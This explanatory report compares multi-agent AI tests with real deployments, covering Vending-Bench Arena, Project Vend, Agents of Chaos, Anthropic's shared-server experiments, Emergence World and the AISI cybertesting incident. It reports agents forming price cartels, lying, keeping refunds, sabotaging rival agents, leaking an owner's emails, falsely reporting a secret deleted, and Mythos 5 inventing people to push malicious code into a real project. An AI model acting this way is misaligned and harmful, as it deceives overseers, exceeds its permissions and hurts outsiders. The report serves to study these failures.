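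A change in training may explain the improvement in Opus 4.8. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the lying, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds to training specific to business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that the behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed this training from Opus 4.8.

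"Disappeared" is too strong for the cartels, since Andon Labs still found some, but it fits the deception better. It is also unclear from this second-hand account whether Anthropic changed only the training in question. Opus 4.8 may have differed from its predecessors in other ways, and removing both kinds of training together can't show which one was responsible. Still, the explanation is plausible, because an agent that learns to protect itself from dishonest competitors may also learn to treat every competitor as an opponent. If the explanation is correct, a model's tendency to collude depends partly on training choices that can change with the next release. The improvement in other behaviour did not last, since Andon Labs saw power-seeking and deceptive negotiation return in Fable 5.

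Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Arena knew they were in a simulation. A model that would fix prices in a game might refuse to do so for a real company. The article also reports that misconduct was more common in the Arena than in the single-agent version. That may be because of the competition, or because an agent without competitors has nobody to fix prices with.

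### Project Vend, a shop with real customers

In Project Vend, which began in mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real business, a small shop in a San Francisco office, as IntuitionLabs describes. In December 2025, Anthropic's testers and journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version with two agents, one running a vending kiosk and one acting as its chief executive. The vending agent received $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business lost its money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

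The agents at the kiosk and in the Arena both made decisions that a sensible owner would have rejected, but their failures were almost opposite. The agent that journalists dealt with at the kiosk was careless with its money and bought a games console. In the simulation, Opus 4.6 guarded its money so closely that it kept a customer's refund. Someone who had seen only the simulated results would have wrongly expected the kiosk agent to be ruthless.

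Part of the difference may come from the models, since the kiosk test took place before the release of Opus 4.6. The kiosk's users were also deliberately testing the agent and could keep trying new approaches, whereas a simulated customer who doesn't get a refund can do little about it. Andon Labs has tried to narrow this gap with Vending-Bench 2, which includes suppliers that try to exploit the agent and, according to Epoch AI, draws on lessons from real deployments.

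No study here combines real competitors, real money and language-model agents whose reasoning researchers can read. Project Vend can't show whether Claude would fix prices in a real market, because the kiosk had no competing agent to fix them with. The petrol stations had real competitors and customers, but nobody outside the companies could inspect their software. In the Arena, researchers can read every email, but the money isn't real.

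Such a study may soon be possible. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and that Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, has too. Researchers could compare prices on routes where only one airline uses such a tool with prices on routes where all of them do, as Assad and colleagues did for petrol.

Authorities could also test pricing algorithms more directly than outside researchers can. Calvano and colleagues suggest that they demand a copy of a suspected algorithm and run it in a simulation of its own market, where they could force price cuts and observe the response. For a language-model agent, they would need the model, the exact prompt and the agent's saved notes. In the experiments with GPT-4, changing a few lines of the prompt moved profits close to the monopoly level.

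## What deployed language-model agents do, compared with the tests

Researchers have studied pricing both in simulated markets and at real petrol stations. For most other behaviour of groups of AI agents, they have not done both, and they have barely tested some of it even in simulation.

A literature survey that started from 500 Google Scholar results ended with 32 papers that evaluate several language-model agents together. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together. About half measured conflict between agents whose goals differ, and only 5 measured collusion, where agents cooperate but shouldn't. Some papers measured more than one of these. All five collusion papers used party games (Avalon, Werewolf, or word-guessing games).

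These counts are approximate because one person sorted the search results after a language model had screened them. The survey also leaves out the 2024 pricing experiments with GPT-4, which measured collusion without a party game, and it predates the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. The imbalance is still large enough to matter. Hiding its role well in Avalon shows that an agent is able to collude, but it is poor evidence that the agent would do so.

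### Forecasting choices from a handful of games

No company can test an agent in every situation, so it would help if a few games could predict the rest. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theoretic scenarios. Their method uses a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others. They measured the forecasts with

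R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²,

where y_i is what the model did in scenario i, ŷ_i is the forecast and ȳ is the average over all scenarios. A forecaster who always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The method averaged 0.51 and reached 0.70 at best.

An R² of 0.51 means that the forecasts remove about half of the squared error, which reduces the typical error by about 30% (√0.49 = 0.7). If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the forecasts would typically be off by 14 points. That is a good result for so little data, and it suggests that models behave fairly consistently within this kind of game.

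Other findings from the study suggest that these habits may not hold elsewhere. The same instruction to be "rational" pushed different families of models in opposite directions, so adding one line to a deployed agent's prompt could make an earlier forecast wrong. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the language and wording of a game sometimes affect choices as much as the model does.

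A new model release may need new forecasts too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used a set of 38 games and found that models play competitive games more and more alike but still differ in how much they cooperate. The set is designed for reuse, so testers can track how behaviour changes between model generations.

### Search skills from a fictional world

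Simulated worlds can also be used to train models, and the skills learned there sometimes carry over well. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used rules to generate fictional communities, with a short article about each person's family and friends. A language model had to search these articles to answer questions such as who is "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice". The rules also produced the correct answers, so a program could score every attempt.

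The researchers trained four small open models on about 55,000 such questions, then tested them on six established search benchmarks. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. All four models improved on all six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, a harder and newer test.

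All the training text was fictional, so the models can't have improved by memorising facts. Part of the gain may come from learning the required format for search requests, which small models can get wrong. Training a model on the format alone would show how much. The largest relative gain, from 3.8 to 27.0 for a Llama model, was on a copy of a real benchmark in which the content had been replaced with invented material, but the improvement on benchmarks about the real world is also large and consistent.

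Training on real Wikipedia questions worked better on the older Wikipedia benchmarks, but its advantage shrank on newer ones and disappeared for the Qwen models. Training on one kind of fictional question made the models worse at real searches. If the question mentioned a rare attribute, a model could paste the whole question into the search box and find the right article at once, so it never learned to break a problem into steps.

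PhantomEnvironments is good evidence that a capability can transfer from an artificial world to a real task, at least when the agent searches the same way in both. It doesn't test conduct, because there is one agent, the correct answer is fixed, and nobody loses anything if the agent takes a shortcut. Za and colleagues studied conduct, but used games to forecast behaviour in other games. To show that games predict conduct in deployment, researchers would have to use them to forecast, for instance, how often a purchasing agent will break an agreement with a supplier, and then check the forecast against records of the agent's work.

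### Agents with email accounts and a command line

Since few such records are public, the closest substitute is to give agents real tools and observe what they do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this for two weeks in February 2026. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, files and scheduled tasks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then tried to mislead or break the agents.

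In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a password secret, and later to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After asking for confirmation, it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email on the provider's website, and had to reinstall the mail software.

Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's email, but gave a researcher the entire email, including the number, when the researcher asked for the text. When the researcher made a third request and presented it as urgent, the agent listed 124 emails and then gave the contents of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Agents also responded to routine requests by leaving programs running with no end point, and two agents told to reply to each other kept doing so for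 about an hour.

Shapira and colleagues documented eleven cases and aimed to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. The set-up also made failures more likely. OpenClaw's security advice warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, and the researchers removed the usual limits on tools. Some attacks still failed, including an attempt to obtain the agents' configuration files.

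Humans started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used their scheduling tools to work independently, even when told to act autonomously. Most of the failures described above therefore came from agents obeying the wrong person or following instructions too literally, rather than pursuing plans of their own.

### Three agents on one server

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments that fall between a game and a live trial. Besides running the pricing game, it gave groups of Claude agents working computers and software in controlled, repeatable situations.

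One test was based on behaviour Anthropic had seen in real deployment. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Every model it tested soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents. Agents disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as a rival's.

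With Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of episodes, and the agents often apologized and asked a human to decide. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

The truce rate makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. A company whose server was involved would also have cared about the hours of lockout. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute peacefully with a performance contest between the programming languages. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions, though no user had agreed to this. The agent working in Rust had also looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

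### Shared code, job queues and group decisions

In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. In larger groups, a smaller share of the proposed code changes made it into the game, and the drop was steep for the older models. Eighty Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and left most of them unfinished.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, which looks like better teamwork. Anthropic checked this with a measure of code sharing. If p_f is the proportion of file f that an agent wrote, its score is

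Σ_f p_f (1 − p_f) / Σ_f p_f.

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/1.2, or about 0.13. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low because they avoided conflicts mostly by staying out of each other's files. The merge rate alone would have been as misleading as the win rate in StarCraft, where agents could win without looking at their teammates. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work, and none of the models produced a good game.

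Coordination helped more clearly when the work was easy to divide. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. About half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code where the separate agents hadn't been told to look. Within the parts that both searched, the two methods used about as much computation per flaw.

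When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and couldn't communicate, they wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Anthropic attributes this partly to the similarity between copies of the same model. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name.

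Similar agents can also be wrong together. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, when combined, favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because the private facts either didn't reach the other agents or didn't persuade them.

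Too much trust also caused errors. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Telling agents to be more sceptical might help with the lying scout but make the group decisions worse, because those required agents to believe a colleague who disagreed with everyone else.

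### What the games had already shown

Several of these failures would not have surprised anyone who knew the games. The table pairs some of them with the closest earlier result.

| With real tools | Closest result in a game | What the game lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flooded a job queue | Agents emptied the lake in GovSim | Programs that repeat an action thousands of times |
| Agents locked rivals out of a server | Agents in Gathering removed rivals with a beam | Lasting control over a rival's access |
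| Groups ignored what one member knew | Agents in Four Bridges doubted an honest warning | Evidence spread across several members |
| An agent gave private emails to a stranger | No close match | An owner with private data, and outsiders who want it |
| An agent wrongly reported that a secret was gone | No close match | A person who relies on the agent's report |

The games had therefore shown some of the motives and mistakes, but little about their scale or form. In GovSim, each agent made one decision a month, which limited the damage five agents could do before the next discussion. An agent with a command line can turn one bad decision into a program that keeps running without the agent.

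The deployed agents' failures that have no close match in the tests mostly depend on something that games leave out by design. In a game, the program identifies which player is acting and rejects illegal moves. But anyone can email instructions to a deployed agent that has an email account, and an agent's own computer will run nearly any command the agent enters. A game also calculates the score from the true state of its world, so an agent gains nothing by falsely reporting success, whereas an employer who reads only a deployed agent's report may never find out that it is false.

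### Emergence World

Some researchers have tried to close this gap with larger and longer simulations. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, live news and weather from New York, and internet access. Agents kept diaries, had to maintain their energy to survive, and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. Explicit rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. The researchers ran the town for 15 days with each of four models, and once more with a mixture of all four.

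| Model | Survivors in its own town | Banned acts, own town | Banned acts, mixed town | Confirmed deceptions, own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 |

The percentages are the share of all actions that were punches, thefts or arson. Every agent in the Grok town died within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents did little of anything and never cast a vote, so their low figures are not a sign of good character. In the mixed town, three agents survived.

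The deception counts are more careful than most because the researchers checked the statements that a language model flagged as suspicious against the town's records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town, partly because the model had flagged agents who truthfully reported someone else's crime. In most of the Claude agents' confirmed deceptions, an agent asked for money by falsely claiming to have none left. The count of 18 excludes 11 other flags for deceptions that the agents had announced as experiments.

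Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the makers of a simulated town consider it the best way to find out how AI may behave in the real world. They argue that ordinary tests resemble exams, while deployed agents run for weeks, build up memories and deal with other companies' agents. The shorter games do leave out these conditions. But although the town has live weather, its crimes are still simulated. An agent punches someone by calling a tool that the designers built for punching, and no customer-service agent has such a tool. The town's agents must also find energy or die, a rule that few deployed agents face.

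The number of runs is a more serious problem. Akkil and colleagues ran each condition "several times" and report that the overall pattern was consistent, but they don't say how many runs they did or give the results of each. All the published figures come from one run per condition, which they chose as representative. They acknowledge that this can't support a ranking of models, and that they used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

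It also weakens their most interesting conclusion, that an agent's safety depends on the other agents around it. Claude's rise from 0% to 0.04% in the mixed town consists of three acts, all by the same agent. Two of the three Gemini agents there committed 216 of the town's 237 banned acts, while the third committed 3. When agents with the same model differ that much in the same town, a difference between two towns could easily be chance. Grok's drop from 4.6% to 0.4% is larger and may be real, perhaps because calmer neighbours gave its agents less to retaliate against, but the evidence for it comes from only three agents in one run.

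Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears both here and in Anthropic's server experiment, which allows a rare comparison of the same model in two settings. It committed no banned acts in the town where every agent was Claude, but most of its episodes on the server ended with a lockout or an unresolved fight. The town's agents had explicit rules against harming each other and could all survive together, while the server's agents had incompatible instructions and nobody had mentioned sabotage. The town results alone would have been a poor guide to how the model behaved on the server.

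### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, some agents acted outside the simulation in which they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated computer network. To see the most the models could do, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

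Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but notes that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in 44. The 21% is not an estimate of how often the model would do this at work, because the test had open internet access and missing filters, and some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI points out that the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the model also acted this way in runs with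 correct instructions.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. A Gym-style `reset` prevents this by restoring the whole world, but AISI could reset only its simulated network, not the internet. This was also a kind of cooperation that isn't possible in a game of Avalon.

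The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. This is a fair criticism of the set-up, and AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered open internet access as models improved. But the conditions only made the behaviour possible, since nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone and most runs stayed within the task. AISI also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need the instruction.

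It is unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that the people were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, as it had in the original incident, but its reasons were invalid. AISI (2026) reports in a post about the investigation that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

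This result is limited because the target in the replay was not real, and the model may have disbelieved the statement. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its written belief that everything was simulated may therefore have been more an excuse for attacking than the reason it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

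Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Changing the models' awareness while keeping the scenario fixed, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would help show which is right.

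OpenAI also reported a 2026 incident in which agents under test acted on real systems at Hugging Face, the company that helped to launch OpenEnv. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In these four, an outside partner's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, whereas AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. The models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

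Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident happened in one of them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, relying partly on Claude to judge which were worrying, and found no other incidents as serious. These figures don't give a meaningful incident rate, because most of the 481 million runs probably had no route to a real system.

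In these four cases, the prompt gave any model that believed it good reason to think that nobody could get hurt. A deployed agent's prompt is unlikely to contain such a statement, but Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion in AISI's test through its own bad reasoning. An agent that mistakes real people for part of a test may behave worse, and a customer with an odd name or an implausible request could be enough to cause the mistake. Testers usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in deployment. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and designs its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task.
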